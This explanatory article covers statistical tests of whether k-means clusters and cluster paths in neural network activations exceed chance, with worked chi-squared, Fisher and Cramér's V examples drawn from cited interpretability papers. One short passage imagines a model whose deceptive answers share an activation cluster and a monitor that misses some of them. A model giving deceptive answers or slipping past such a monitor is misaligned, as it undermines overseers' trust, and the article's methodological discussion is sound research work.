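# Testing whether clusters and paths in neural network activations exceed chance

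## What does a study claim when it says activations form clusters or paths?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. We can picture it as a point in space with one dimension for each number, so a list of two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model whose layers produce 2,880 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word).

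Nobody can visualize a space of 2,880 dimensions, so researchers often search it for groups of activations. If the activations of many inputs lie close together, the network may process those inputs similarly. If an input's activations move from one group to another across the layers, the sequence of groups might summarize how the network processed that input.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so the vector after layer 12 is the vector after layer 11 plus an update. The vectors at neighbouring layers therefore resemble each other, whatever the network has learned.

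### Grouping activations with k-means

K-means is a common tool for finding groups. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their centres.

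For example, four activations might be the single numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7, with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the algorithm assigns 1 to the first centre and the other three points to the second, which moves to their average, 5. The point 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches groups. The groups become {1, 2} and {6, 7}, the centres move to 1.5 and 6.5, and the algorithm stops.

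The groups here are easy to see. But k-means would also divide the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 8. The best split into two groups is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, even though the gap between 4 and 5 is no wider than any other. The algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests and assigns every point to one of them.

### From clusters to paths

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) build a path in two phases. They first run the training data through a trained network, record the activations at selected layers, cluster each layer separately and store the cluster centres. Then they send a new input through the network and record the number of the nearest centre at each of those layers. An input nearest to centre 2 in the first layer, centre 5 in the second and centre 1 in the third has the cluster path 2→5→1. The numbers are only labels, so cluster 2 in one layer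 has no special connection with cluster 2 in the next.

The number of possible paths is the product of the number of clusters in each layer, K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L for L layers. Three layers with six clusters each allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 paths, and four allow 1,296. Kroeger and Bindschaedler grouped activations from four layers of a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) into 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which allows 800,000 paths. Their images followed 28,712 of these paths, or 3.6%. The 100 most frequent paths covered 17% of the images.

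The early form of the method comes from İrsoy and Alpaydın's *PathFinder* (2022). They trained a small network on MNIST, 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and grouped the activations of its second hidden layer into 30 clusters and those of its third into 15. They then drew a Sankey diagram of how images moved between clusters, in which the width of each band shows how many inputs make a given transition. Four paths accounted for 97.3% of the zeros. These paths started in four different second-layer clusters and passed through the same third-layer cluster. İrsoy and Alpaydın interpreted them as four styles of writing a zero.

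They report no comparison with chance, and two features of the set-up would produce something like this result anyway. The network classified 99.25% of test images correctly, so it had to separate the digits somewhere before the output, and we would expect zeros to share a late cluster. Using 30 clusters for ten digits also gives an average of three per digit. The four routes for the zeros may reflect four handwriting styles, or they may largely reflect the choice of 30 clusters.

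### Four claims in one sentence

A statement such as "the model's activations form clusters that trace its processing" can mean several things. It can mean that the activations fall into distinct groups with few activations between them, that the groups match human labels such as animals and tools, that most inputs follow only a few of the possible paths, or that the group an input falls into affects the model's output.

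People who rely on interpretability to judge a model usually need the claim that the model uses the clusters or paths. For example, an auditor might find that the prompts on which a model gives deceptive answers share a cluster. If the cluster plays a part in the deception, monitoring or altering it may help. But if the cluster just groups long prompts, and the prompts that drew deceptive answers in the sample happened to be long, a monitor built on it will miss deceptive answers to short prompts.

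In an invented example, a researcher feeds a small model twelve words, six for animals and six for tools, and clusters the activations at three layers into 3, 3 and 2 groups. This gives 18 possible paths (3 × 3 × 2), of which the words occupy three.

| Words | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse, cow, goat, sheep, pig | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| hammer, saw, drill, chisel | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| rake, spade, hen | 2 | 1 | 2 |

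To show that the words form distinct groups, the researcher has to look at the distances between them. A wide gap may separate the five words in cluster 1 of the last layer from the seven in cluster 2. Or the words may lie along a continuous line, from sheep through hen and spade to hammer, which k-means has cut in the middle. The table looks the same in both cases. It would help to check whether an algorithm that can leave points unassigned finds the same two groups.

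Testing whether clusters match human labels requires a different comparison. All five words in cluster 1 of the last layer are animals. Calculating how often that would happen by luck requires a null hypothesis, an exact statement of what chance alone would produce. Here it could be that labels and clusters are unrelated, so that any five of the twelve words were equally likely to form the small cluster. Of the 792 ways to choose five words from twelve, six contain only animals and six contain only tools, so a cluster of five would have a single label in 12 of 792 cases, or about 1.5%. This is a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. (The chi-squared statistic serves the same purpose for larger tables of counts.) The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't show that "animal"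 is the right label. The hen is in the cluster with the tools, so "mammal" would fit all twelve words, while "animal" fits eleven.

To test the claim about concentration, the researcher needs to know how many paths the words would occupy without any special routing. If each word landed on one of the 18 paths at random, the twelve words would occupy about nine on average, since 18 × (1 − (17/18)¹²) ≈ 8.9. The words in the table occupy only three. However, each word's layer-1 cluster determines its clusters in the other two layers, and a residual stream that carried the same vector forward almost unchanged could produce exactly this pattern. A fair baseline therefore has to preserve the cluster sizes and the similarity between neighbouring layers.

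None of this shows whether the model uses the structure. To test that, the researcher has to intervene in the model. For example, the researcher could shift the activation of "horse" in layer 2 towards the tools, by the difference between the two occupied centres, and see whether the model stops treating the word as an animal when it answers a question such as whether a horse eats. The researcher would compare the result with that of a random shift of the same length, because any large enough disturbance may change an answer.

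### Why a test of one claim does not establish another

K-means always divides data into groups, so a study can find a good match with labels, or a useful set of categories, in activations that have no gaps at all. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) applies k-means to token embeddings, the vectors that represent each vocabulary entry at the input of a language model, and reports silhouette values between 0.003 and 0.075. The silhouette compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It approaches 1 for well-separated groups and is near 0 for points on a border. The paper explicitly does not treat these values as evidence of well-separated clusters, and its method needs only a workable division of the vocabulary.

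Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid world and clustered the sentences of its written reasoning, using the average activation of each sentence. K-means assigned every sentence to one of 12 clusters. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned, classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise. A reader who saw only the k-means result would not know that most of the sentences could be left unassigned. The HDBSCAN result does not prove that the sentences lack structure, since its results depend on its settings and it may miss groups that differ in subtler ways. In *transformers resist their own architecture*, a post on the forum LessWrong about tokens within single prompts, HDBSCAN placed roughly half of the tokens in clusters, under a permissive setting that let two tokens count as a cluster.

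Activations can also have structure without forming separate groups. *scientists make sense of shapes in the minds of the models*, another LessWrong post, describes activations that form curves, loops and helices. An earlier paper, *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), treats a prompt's passage through the layers as a continuous trajectory. It finds that trajectories gather along a low-dimensional curved surface and that an equation with few parameters approximates them well. Dividing such a surface into clusters would still yield paths, and those paths might even predict something about the input, but the analyst would have imposed the boundaries.

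A label match can also point to the wrong label. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red patch to most of the cat pictures and a blue patch to most of the dog pictures. One cluster path contained 4,578 pictures, of which 4,526 (98.9%) showed dogs and 4,576 had a blue patch, so the path matched "blue patch" even better than "dog". When the patch colours were random, the network's accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 54%, close to guessing between two classes, which shows that it had relied on the colour. The match with "dog" was real, and no p-value would have exposed this problem. Randomising the colours did, but it doesn't show whether the network used the colour-related clusters produced by İrsoy and Alpaydın's method or its successor.

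The finding that tokens concentrate on few paths is perhaps the easiest to overrate, because the number of possible paths grows so fast with the number of layers. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects which of them process a given token. A path here is a sequence of experts rather than clusters. With 16 experts in each of 24 layers, there are 16²⁴ possible paths, or about 10²⁹. Gu and colleagues observe that tokens follow a small fraction of these paths and that the paths align with linguistic function, with some mostly handling punctuation and others names or verbs of speech. But they measured routing on about 7 million tokens, which would occupy only a minute fraction of the possible paths even if no two tokens shared one.

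The same limit applies to their measure of spread. They report a routing entropy of 22.20 bits for ordinary routing, where higher entropy means that tokens spread over more paths. Entropy calculated directly from the path counts of 7 million tokens cannot exceed log₂(7,000,000), or about 22.7 bits, which it reaches when every token takes a different path. If the 22.20 bits were calculated this way, the figure may reflect the sample size as much as the network.

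Gu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether a network uses its paths. They trained a network briefly, identified its most frequent paths, and continued training with tokens restricted to the top 10, 100 or 500. Average accuracy was 46.22% with 10 paths, 48.18% with 100 and 48.86% with 500, compared with 48.71% without a restriction. So 500 paths are enough for a network that learns to work within them, but a network trained without the restriction could still depend on rarer ones.

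An expert path records part of the computation, because a router sends the token to each expert on the path, whereas a cluster path depends on where an analyst's cluster centres lie. Kroeger and Bindschaedler start from the hypothesis that inputs with the same cluster path pass through the same intermediate concepts, and they acknowledge that their paths show correlation and do not guarantee causation.

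Other measurements also show a gap between the information in activations and its use. At one site in gpt-oss-20b, Okcu and colleagues could predict from the activations how settled the model was on its next action. They then tried to steer the model toward a particular action by adding a direction associated with it. The model switched to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same length. They conclude only that the edits they tried did not reliably control the action, not that the model ignores the information.

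## How does a chi-squared test compare clusters with labels?

To check whether clusters match human labels, a researcher can count how many inputs with each label fall into each cluster. The counts form a contingency table, with a row for each cluster and a column for each label. The chi-squared test, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, measures how far these counts are from what we would expect if clusters and labels were unrelated.

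The invented example of twelve words gives a table small enough to check by hand. In the last layer, k-means put five of the six animals in cluster 1, and the hen and all six tools in cluster 2.

| | Animals | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Half of the words are animals. If the clusters had nothing to do with the labels, about half of the words in each cluster would be animals too, which means 2.5 in cluster 1 and 3.5 in cluster 2. These averages are the expected counts. For any cell in any table, with n inputs in total, the expected count is

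E = (row total × column total) / n

For animals in cluster 1, this is 5 × 6 / 12 = 2.5. Pearson's statistic then adds up the differences between the observed counts, O, and the expected counts:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling out. Dividing by E measures each difference relative to the expected count, because a difference of 2.5 is large when we expected 2.5 words and negligible when we expected 2,500. In this table every cell differs from its expected count by 2.5, so χ² = 6.25/2.5 + 6.25/2.5 + 6.25/3.5 + 6.25/3.5 ≈ 8.57.

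Whether 8.57 is large depends on the size of the table, because each extra cell adds something to the sum even when the clusters and labels are unrelated. We measure the table's size by its degrees of freedom, (rows − 1) × (columns − 1), which is the number of cells we can fill in freely before the row and column totals determine the rest. This table has one degree of freedom, because once we know that cluster 1 has five animals, it must have no tools, and cluster 2 must have one animal and six tools.

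If clusters and labels are unrelated, the statistic's average is about equal to its degrees of freedom, and in large samples the statistic closely follows the chi-squared distribution. The p-value is the share of that distribution at or above the observed value. A statistic of 8.57 with 1 degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.003, but counting the possible arrangements of these words gave 0.015. The two differ because the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation when expected counts are this small.

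### Cats, dogs and coloured patches

Kroeger and Bindschaedler published a much larger table in their experiment with coloured patches. They took the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and placed a coloured 8-by-8-pixel patch at a random position in each image. The patch's colour matched the label (cat or dog) in 90% of the images in the normal version of the data, and was random in the corrupted version. They trained a small convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, for 100 passes through the normal version.

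Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude from the fall in accuracy to 54% on the corrupted test images that the network had learned only the patch colours and no features of the animals. That may be slightly too strong. CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test images of cats and dogs, and if they used all of them, 54% would be 1,080 correct answers, where guessing would average 1,000. Applying the same formula to the counts of correct and incorrect answers gives 80²/1,000 + 80²/1,000 = 12.8, with 1 degree of freedom and a p-value of about 0.0003. The network would then have learned a little about the animals, although far too little to be useful.

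The paths come from the activations of 10,000 images at four layers, grouped into 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters respectively. This allows 24 paths, three of which together contained 9,997 of the images. The expected counts below are calculated from the published counts.

| Path | Cats | Dogs | Total | Expected cats | Expected dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,578 | 2,289.2 | 2,288.8 |
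| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,572 | 2,286.2 | 2,285.8 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | 847 | 423.5 | 423.5 |
| Total | 4,999 | 4,998 | 9,997 | | |

The table almost certainly counts the normal training images, although the published caption mentions both normal and corrupted images. The column totals fit CIFAR-10's training set, which has 5,000 images each of cats and dogs, while the test set has only 1,000 of each. About 91% of the images in the table also have a red or blue patch and follow one of the two large paths, as we would expect if 90% of patches followed the colour rule and a few of the others happened to be red or blue. The even mix of cats and dogs on the path 1→0→0→2 therefore seems to come from training images that broke the rule, not from the corrupted set.

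Summing over the six cells gives χ² ≈ 8,782, with (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom. By chance alone, χ² would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is e^(−χ²/2), or about 10⁻¹⁹⁰⁷. Kroeger and Bindschaedler settled on three clusters in the last layer after noticing a region that fitted neither the cat/red nor the dog/blue rule. The p-value isn't adjusted for that choice, but this hardly matters with a statistic this large.

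### Which cells are responsible?

A large χ² indicates that the table as a whole departs from independence, but not where. Standardised residuals locate the departure. Each is the difference between the observed and the expected count, divided by the standard deviation that this difference would have if paths and labels were unrelated:

residual = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − row total/n) × (1 − column total/n))

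Under the null hypothesis most residuals lie between −2 and 2. For dogs on the path 0→1→1→1, the difference is 4,526 − 2,288.8 = 2,237.2 and the standard deviation is 24.9, so the residual is about 90. For cats on the path 1→0→0→0 it is also about 90. For cats on the mixed path it is −0.5, well within the range of chance. (In a table with two columns, the residuals in a row have the same size and opposite signs, so the other three cells add nothing new.)

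The residuals matter because researchers often run one test on a whole table and then interpret every cluster in it. Here the test supports interpreting two paths, which together contain 92% of the images, but gives no reason to link the remaining path to either animal.

### How strong is the association?

Chi-squared grows with the number of inputs even if the proportions stay the same. Suppose one path contains 54 cats and 46 dogs, and another contains 46 cats and 54 dogs. Then χ² = 1.28 with 1 degree of freedom, and p is about 0.26. With a hundred times as many images in the same proportions, χ² rises to 128 and p falls to about 10⁻²⁹, even though an image's path predicts its class no better than before.

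Cramér's V removes this dependence on sample size:

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

where m is the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the table matches the expected counts exactly. It reaches 1 if the variable with more categories completely determines the other, as when every path contains a single class. In the example above, V is 0.08 with 200 images and 0.08 with 20,000. For the table of cats and dogs it is √(8,782 / 9,997) ≈ 0.94.

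Kroeger and Bindschaedler instead measure the match with what they call weighted purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path. They report 0.96 for the normal test images (0.95 when calculated from the published table) and 0.54 for the corrupted ones. Purity is easy to understand, but its lowest possible value depends on the mix of classes. With equal numbers of cats and dogs it cannot fall below 0.5, and if 90% of the images showed dogs it could not fall below 0.9, however uninformative the paths were. A chi-squared test accounts for the class mix in its expected counts.

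### What does the strong match come from?

In this table, the last-layer cluster determines the whole path. Images in cluster 1 of the last layer all followed 0→1→1→1, those in cluster 0 all followed 1→0→0→0, and those in cluster 2 all followed 1→0→0→2. A table of last-layer clusters against labels would contain the same numbers and give the same χ², so the V of 0.94 is not evidence about the network's route through its layers.

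The last layer here consists of the network's output scores for "cat" and "dog". A network that gets 96.5% of a balanced set right, with its errors spread evenly, has a V of 0.93 between its answers and the labels. So the association between paths and labels is about as strong as we would expect from the network's accuracy alone, without looking at earlier layers.

The earlier layers contain much of the same information. All three divide the images in the table the same way, into 4,578 that are nearly all dogs and 5,419 that are mostly cats. The V for this division is about 0.90, so the network had largely separated the two classes by the first recorded layer. This finding is more informative than the match at the output.

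In another experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to recognise five types of hair in photographs of celebrities, then trained a separate classifier to predict the network's answers from cluster numbers alone. With five clusters in the last layer, the classifier reproduced 71% of the answers from that layer's cluster numbers and 81% from the full path, so the earlier layers added information. A chi-squared test of the full paths against hair types would not have revealed how much the earlier layers contributed, because it does not compare the full path with its last step.

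V also shows that the paths match the patches more closely than they match the animals. V between path and patch colour is above 0.999 for the images with red or blue patches on the two large paths. V between path and animal is 0.98 for all images on those two paths.

The exceptions in the table are more informative than the totals. The path 0→1→1→1 contains 52 cats, but only two of its 4,578 images lack a blue patch, so at least 50 of those cats had blue patches and were grouped with the dogs. By the same reasoning, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the path 1→0→0→0 had red patches. These cats and dogs followed the path that matched their patch colour rather than their animal.

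Two other methods in the experiment support the same conclusion. One finds the 75 training images whose activations are closest to those of a test image. Even in the corrupted data, more than 90% of the neighbours of images with red patches also had red patches. The other estimates which pixels influence the output. For images with red or blue patches, it highlighted the patch and little of the animal.

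### Grammar in GPT-2

Published studies don't always provide enough detail for this kind of check. In 2025, Smigaj used Concept Trajectory Analysis to follow words from cluster to cluster through the layers of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Smigaj reports that 48.5% of 1,228 words converged on shared grammatical paths (χ² = 95.90, p < 0.0001) and concludes that GPT-2 organises words mainly by grammatical function. The abstract includes neither the table behind the statistic nor its degrees of freedom.

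The p-value only loosely limits the size of the table. A χ² of 95.90 gives p < 0.0001 for any table with up to about 50 degrees of freedom, from two paths by two word classes to eight by eight. If the test included all 1,228 words, we can calculate V for tables of different sizes. We can also estimate the typical V by chance, because χ² averages about its degrees of freedom when paths and word classes are unrelated.

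| Paths × word classes | Degrees of freedom | V from χ² = 95.90 | Typical V by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 8 × 8 | 49 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Even the largest of these values indicates a modest association. With two equally common paths and two equally common word classes, a V of 0.28 would mean that 64% of the words on one path were, say, nouns, compared with 36% on the other. Someone who guessed the word class from the path would be right 64% of the time instead of 50%. If the counts meet the test's requirements, this is a real improvement on chance, but the V is far below the 0.94 for cats and dogs. An association this weak is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model sorts words mainly by grammar.

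The 48.5% figure also needs a baseline. It means that about 596 words converged in this way and 632 did not. Suppose 60% of the words on the list were nouns and one path contained 596 words. We would expect about 358 nouns on that path even if GPT-2 ignored grammar entirely, and calling it "the noun path" would be correct for most of its words. Only an excess over 358 would be evidence that the path is related to grammar.

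A study would have to test grammar and meaning on the same words to conclude that grammar matters more. This is difficult because the two overlap. Words for animals are usually nouns, for example, so a path that nouns tend to follow will tend to include words for animals too. The study could test whether nouns for animals and nouns for tools follow different paths. It could also test how often paths separate pairs such as "teach" and "teacher", which are close in meaning but differ in word class. Comparing the strength of association in the two tests would then indicate whether the paths are more closely related to grammar or meaning.

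Other work on GPT-2 gives some support to each side. *A peek inside the black box*, an educational post on LessWrong, examines GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set. It mainly finds that specialised features respond to syntactic patterns rather than concepts, even in later layers. But *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) finds that representations related in meaning draw together in the middle and late layers. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, its convergence index peaked at layer 9 for animals (0.43) and vehicles (0.38), and at layer 10 for emotions (0.41). The peaks were higher in two newer models, at 0.61 for animals in TinyLlama and 0.55 in Qwen2.5.

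These results are not on the same scale as Smigaj's, so they can't show whether GPT-2 organises words more strongly by grammar or by meaning. But they make it less plausible that GPT-2 sorts words by grammar, largely regardless of meaning. Predicting the next word requires both, and a single test of paths against word classes can't detect whether words are also organised by meaning, because the table doesn't include meaning.

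### Association without separate groups

Rejecting the null hypothesis supports one conclusion: clusters and labels are associated in the inputs tested, provided that each input counts as an independent observation. It says nothing about whether the clusters are distinct groups. Imagine 1,000 words spread evenly along a line, with no gaps. At the left end no words are animals, at the right end all of them are, and the proportion rises steadily in between. K-means with two clusters would cut the line in the middle, and on average the table would look like this:

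| | Animals | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 125 | 375 |
| Right half | 375 | 125 |

Every expected count is 250, so χ² = 4 × 125²/250 = 250 and V = 0.5. The p-value is tiny and the association is stronger than any consistent with Smigaj's figures, but the only boundary in the data is the one k-means drew. Words just on either side of it have almost identical positions and are equally likely to be animals.

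In *transformers resist their own architecture*, HDBSCAN found clusters in GPT-2-family models, Bert and Albert. These clusters persisted across layers and prompts but included only about half of the tokens. A chi-squared test on k-means clusters would count the other half in the same way, because k-means assigns every token to a cluster.

The association also does not show that the model uses the difference between clusters. GPT-2's activations might contain information about a word's class because nouns and verbs tend to differ in their endings or frequency. The contingency table would be the same whether or not later layers use that information.

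## How many inputs does the test need?

For the twelve animal and tool words, the chi-squared distribution gave a p-value of about 0.003, while counting the possible arrangements gave 0.015. With enough words, the two methods would agree. The number needed depends on the number of clusters and labels, because the chi-squared approximation works only if the expected count in each cell is large enough. A study also needs enough inputs to detect the association of interest, which often takes more inputs than the approximation does.

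### Why the chi-squared distribution is an approximation

Suppose k-means divides the same words less neatly at another layer.

| | Animals | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Every expected count is 3 and every observed count differs from it by 2, so χ² = 4 × 2²/3 ≈ 5.33. With 1 degree of freedom, the chi-squared distribution gives p = 0.021.

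That distribution is a smooth curve, but the statistic for twelve words can take only a few values. With the row and column totals fixed, the number of animals in cluster 1 determines the whole table. There are 924 ways to choose six of the twelve words for that cluster.

| Animals in cluster 1 | χ² | Arrangements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 400 | 43.3% |
| 2 or 4 | 1.33 | 450 | 48.7% |
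| 1 or 5 | 5.33 | 72 | 7.8% |
| 0 or 6 | 12 | 2 | 0.2% |

The statistic is 5.33 or more in 74 of the 924 arrangements, so the p-value is 74/924, or about 0.080. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. The smooth curve gave a p-value almost four times too small.

Frank Yates brought the curve closer to the exact result by subtracting 0.5 from the size of each difference before squaring it, a correction he recounted fifty years later in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984). Here it gives χ² = 4 × 1.5²/3 = 3 and p = 0.083, close to the exact 0.080. The correction was useful when people did these calculations by hand, but any statistics package can now run Fisher's test instantly. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007) compare five tests in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials* and conclude that Yates's correction is always inferior to Fisher's test.

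### Should the test treat the cluster sizes as fixed?

Fisher's test includes only tables with the same totals as the observed one. The researcher chose six animals and six tools, but k-means determined the cluster sizes, which could have been different. If each word had an independent 50% chance of landing in either cluster, χ² would reach 5.33 in 3.9% of cases rather than 8.0%.

Critics therefore consider Fisher's test too conservative, meaning it misses real associations. In the example, a researcher who requires p < 0.05 could reject the null hypothesis only if the clusters separated animals and tools perfectly. Only 0.2% of arrangements do so, which makes the standard far stricter than the intended 5%. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina recommend looking for alternatives. One is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of tables exactly as extreme as the observed one. In the example,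 the mid-p value is 0.041.

Yates defends Fisher's test with a bet on two samples of five cards, in which each card is equally likely to be red or black. The chance that the first sample has at least three more red cards than the second is 5.5%. It rises to 10.3% if we learn that five of the ten cards are red, and falls to 2.4% if we learn that six are. The total number of red cards doesn't tell us which sample has more of them, but a sensible gambler would still use it to set the odds. Yates argues that a test should use the totals for the same reason. He also blames much of the dispute on fixed thresholds such as 5%, which turn small differences between tests into opposite conclusions.

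Another proposal is to multiply Pearson's statistic by (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of inputs. In *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations*, Campbell (2007) recommends this version for two-by-two tables if every expected count is at least 1, and Fisher's test otherwise. Busing, Weaver and Dubois (2015) agree in *2 × 2 Tables* that the adjusted statistic gives more accurate p-values than Pearson's original.

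The same twelve words therefore give six different p-values.

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pearson's chi-squared | 0.021 |
| Pearson's statistic × (N − 1)/N | 0.027 |
| Cluster sizes free to vary | 0.039 |
| Fisher's test with mid-p | 0.041 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.080 |
| Yates's correction | 0.083 |

Fisher's test seems the most natural choice for clusters, because the usual null hypothesis treats the clusters as fixed and the labels as assigned to them at random. But if a conclusion depends on which of these methods the researcher picks, the best remedy is more data. With 24 words in the same proportions, Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.001 and Fisher's gives 0.003, so the choice hardly matters.

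### The rule of five

For the chi-squared test, textbooks usually advise an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. The observed count can still be zero. For example, the test would work well if we expected 20 animals in a cluster and found none.

Yates traces the rule to Fisher's 1925 textbook, although people more often credit William Cochran. In *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952) and a second paper two years later, Cochran offered a more lenient version for tables with more than one degree of freedom, which allows expected counts as low as 1 if no more than about a fifth of the cells fall below 5. For two-by-two tables, he recommended Fisher's test if there are fewer than 20 inputs, or if there are 20 to 40 and the smallest expected count is below 5. According to Howell, in *Chi-Square Test*, Cochran acknowledged that 5 seemed arbitrary.

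Cochran considered the chi-squared approximation acceptable if, when it gave p = 0.05, the exact value was between 0.04 and 0.06. He didn't explain how he had arrived at his rule, and checking it would have been very laborious in the 1950s. Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked it in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (2018) by calculating exact p-values for 1.3 million tables that satisfied the rule.

The rule worked well for tables of 2 × 4, 2 × 5 and 3 × 3 cells. For 2 × 3 tables, the exact values were often outside Cochran's limits, but only 73 of about a million tables had values outside a wider range of 0.03 to 0.07. The rule worked much less well for 2 × 2 tables. Keeping their values within the wider range required expected counts of at least 10 to 15, and keeping them within Cochran's limits required 256 inputs and expected counts of about 45 to 50. An expected count of 5 is therefore too low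 for 2 × 2 tables and stricter than necessary for many larger ones.

A small change in the number of labelled inputs can also change the false-positive rate substantially. When 32 inputs are split evenly between two clusters, a chi-squared test at the 5% threshold has an actual false-positive rate of 3.2% if 15 inputs have the label of interest, 7.3% if 14 do, and 2.9% if 13 do.

Kroonenberg and Verbeek found the largest errors in tables with equal or proportional totals, because many arrangements then produce exactly the same χ². In their example, six of twelve patients survived. Three of the twelve had no surgery, six had one operation and three had another. χ² is 6.0, just above the critical value of 5.991, so the chi-squared distribution gives p = 0.0498. The exact p-value is 0.12, because 114 of the 924 ways in which six of the twelve could survive give a χ² of at least 6.0. Of those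 114, 112 give exactly 6.0.

This is awkward for interpretability studies, which often use equal numbers of animals and tools, or of true and false statements. Equal groups make the comparison easy to interpret, but a small study that uses them should calculate an exact p-value.

### When to use an exact or simulated p-value

Kroonenberg and Verbeek recommend exact tests for all 2 × 2 and 2 × 3 tables, and for larger tables that don't satisfy Cochran's rule. The chi-squared distribution is reliable for the remaining tables, except those with equal or proportional totals.

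Researchers can estimate in advance whether their table will satisfy the rule. With n inputs, two equally common labels and k clusters of equal size, each expected count is n/(2k), so an expected count of 5 requires ten inputs per cluster, or 120 inputs for twelve clusters. Clusters usually differ in size, which raises the total, and rare labels raise it further. If only 5% of inputs have a label, a cluster needs 100 inputs for that label's expected count to reach 5.

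*Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* (2010) points out that Fisher's exact test becomes unmanageable as the table grows, because the number of possible arrangements increases very rapidly. The researcher can then simulate the p-value by randomly assigning the labels to the inputs many times, calculating χ² each time, and counting how often it is at least as large as the observed value. A thousand simulations estimate a p-value of 0.05 to within about 0.014, and ten thousand to within about 0.004.

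*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to test whether clusters of words are related to human ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. For each cluster, it draws 100,000 random word sets of similar size and compares their ratings with the cluster's. One of the clusters it flags as sensitive to the age at which people learn a word contained only five words with such ratings and seemed to consist entirely of word fragments, and the paper discounts it. Simulation can produce a valid p-value from five ratings, but those five words may not be representative of the rest of the cluster.

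### Too many paths, too few inputs

Expected counts become a much bigger problem when a study tests whole paths instead of clusters in a single layer. Four clusters in each of 12 layers allow 4¹², or about 16.8 million, paths, so a table with two labels would have 33.6 million cells. A study with 10,000 inputs can cover at most 0.06% of the paths. An expected count of 5 in every cell would require about 168 million inputs, spread evenly over all the paths.

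Statisticians call a table sparse if its counts are too small for the chi-squared approximation. *Taxicab Correspondence Analysis of Sparse Contingency Tables* (2015) cites a definition of "very sparse" tables as those with fewer inputs than cells. Leaving out the unoccupied paths reduces the number of cells, but most of the remaining paths may still contain only one or two inputs.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a similar situation in medical data. If a model uses continuous measurements such as age, weight and blood pressure, almost every patient has a unique combination of values. The standard test statistic then no longer follows a chi-squared distribution, and the test may reject the null hypothesis too often or too rarely.

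In the extreme case, each of the twelve words follows its own path. χ² is then 12 however we assign the labels, because every path contains one word with one label. The exact p-value is therefore 1, while the chi-squared distribution with 11 degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.36. Cramér's V is still √(12/12) = 1, its highest possible value, because a path that contains only one word always determines that word's label.

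Purity has the same weakness, since a path with one input is always 100% pure. Paths with a few inputs also look purer than they should. The table below gives the average purity when each input is equally likely to have either of two labels, whatever its path.

| Inputs on the path | Average purity by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |

Weighting the paths by size, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler do, doesn't help if nearly all the paths are small. Their purity of 0.96 for cats and dogs doesn't have this problem, because almost all the images follow three large paths. But the images in their vision transformer experiment followed 28,712 paths, and a purity calculated over so many paths would be hard to interpret without a chance baseline.

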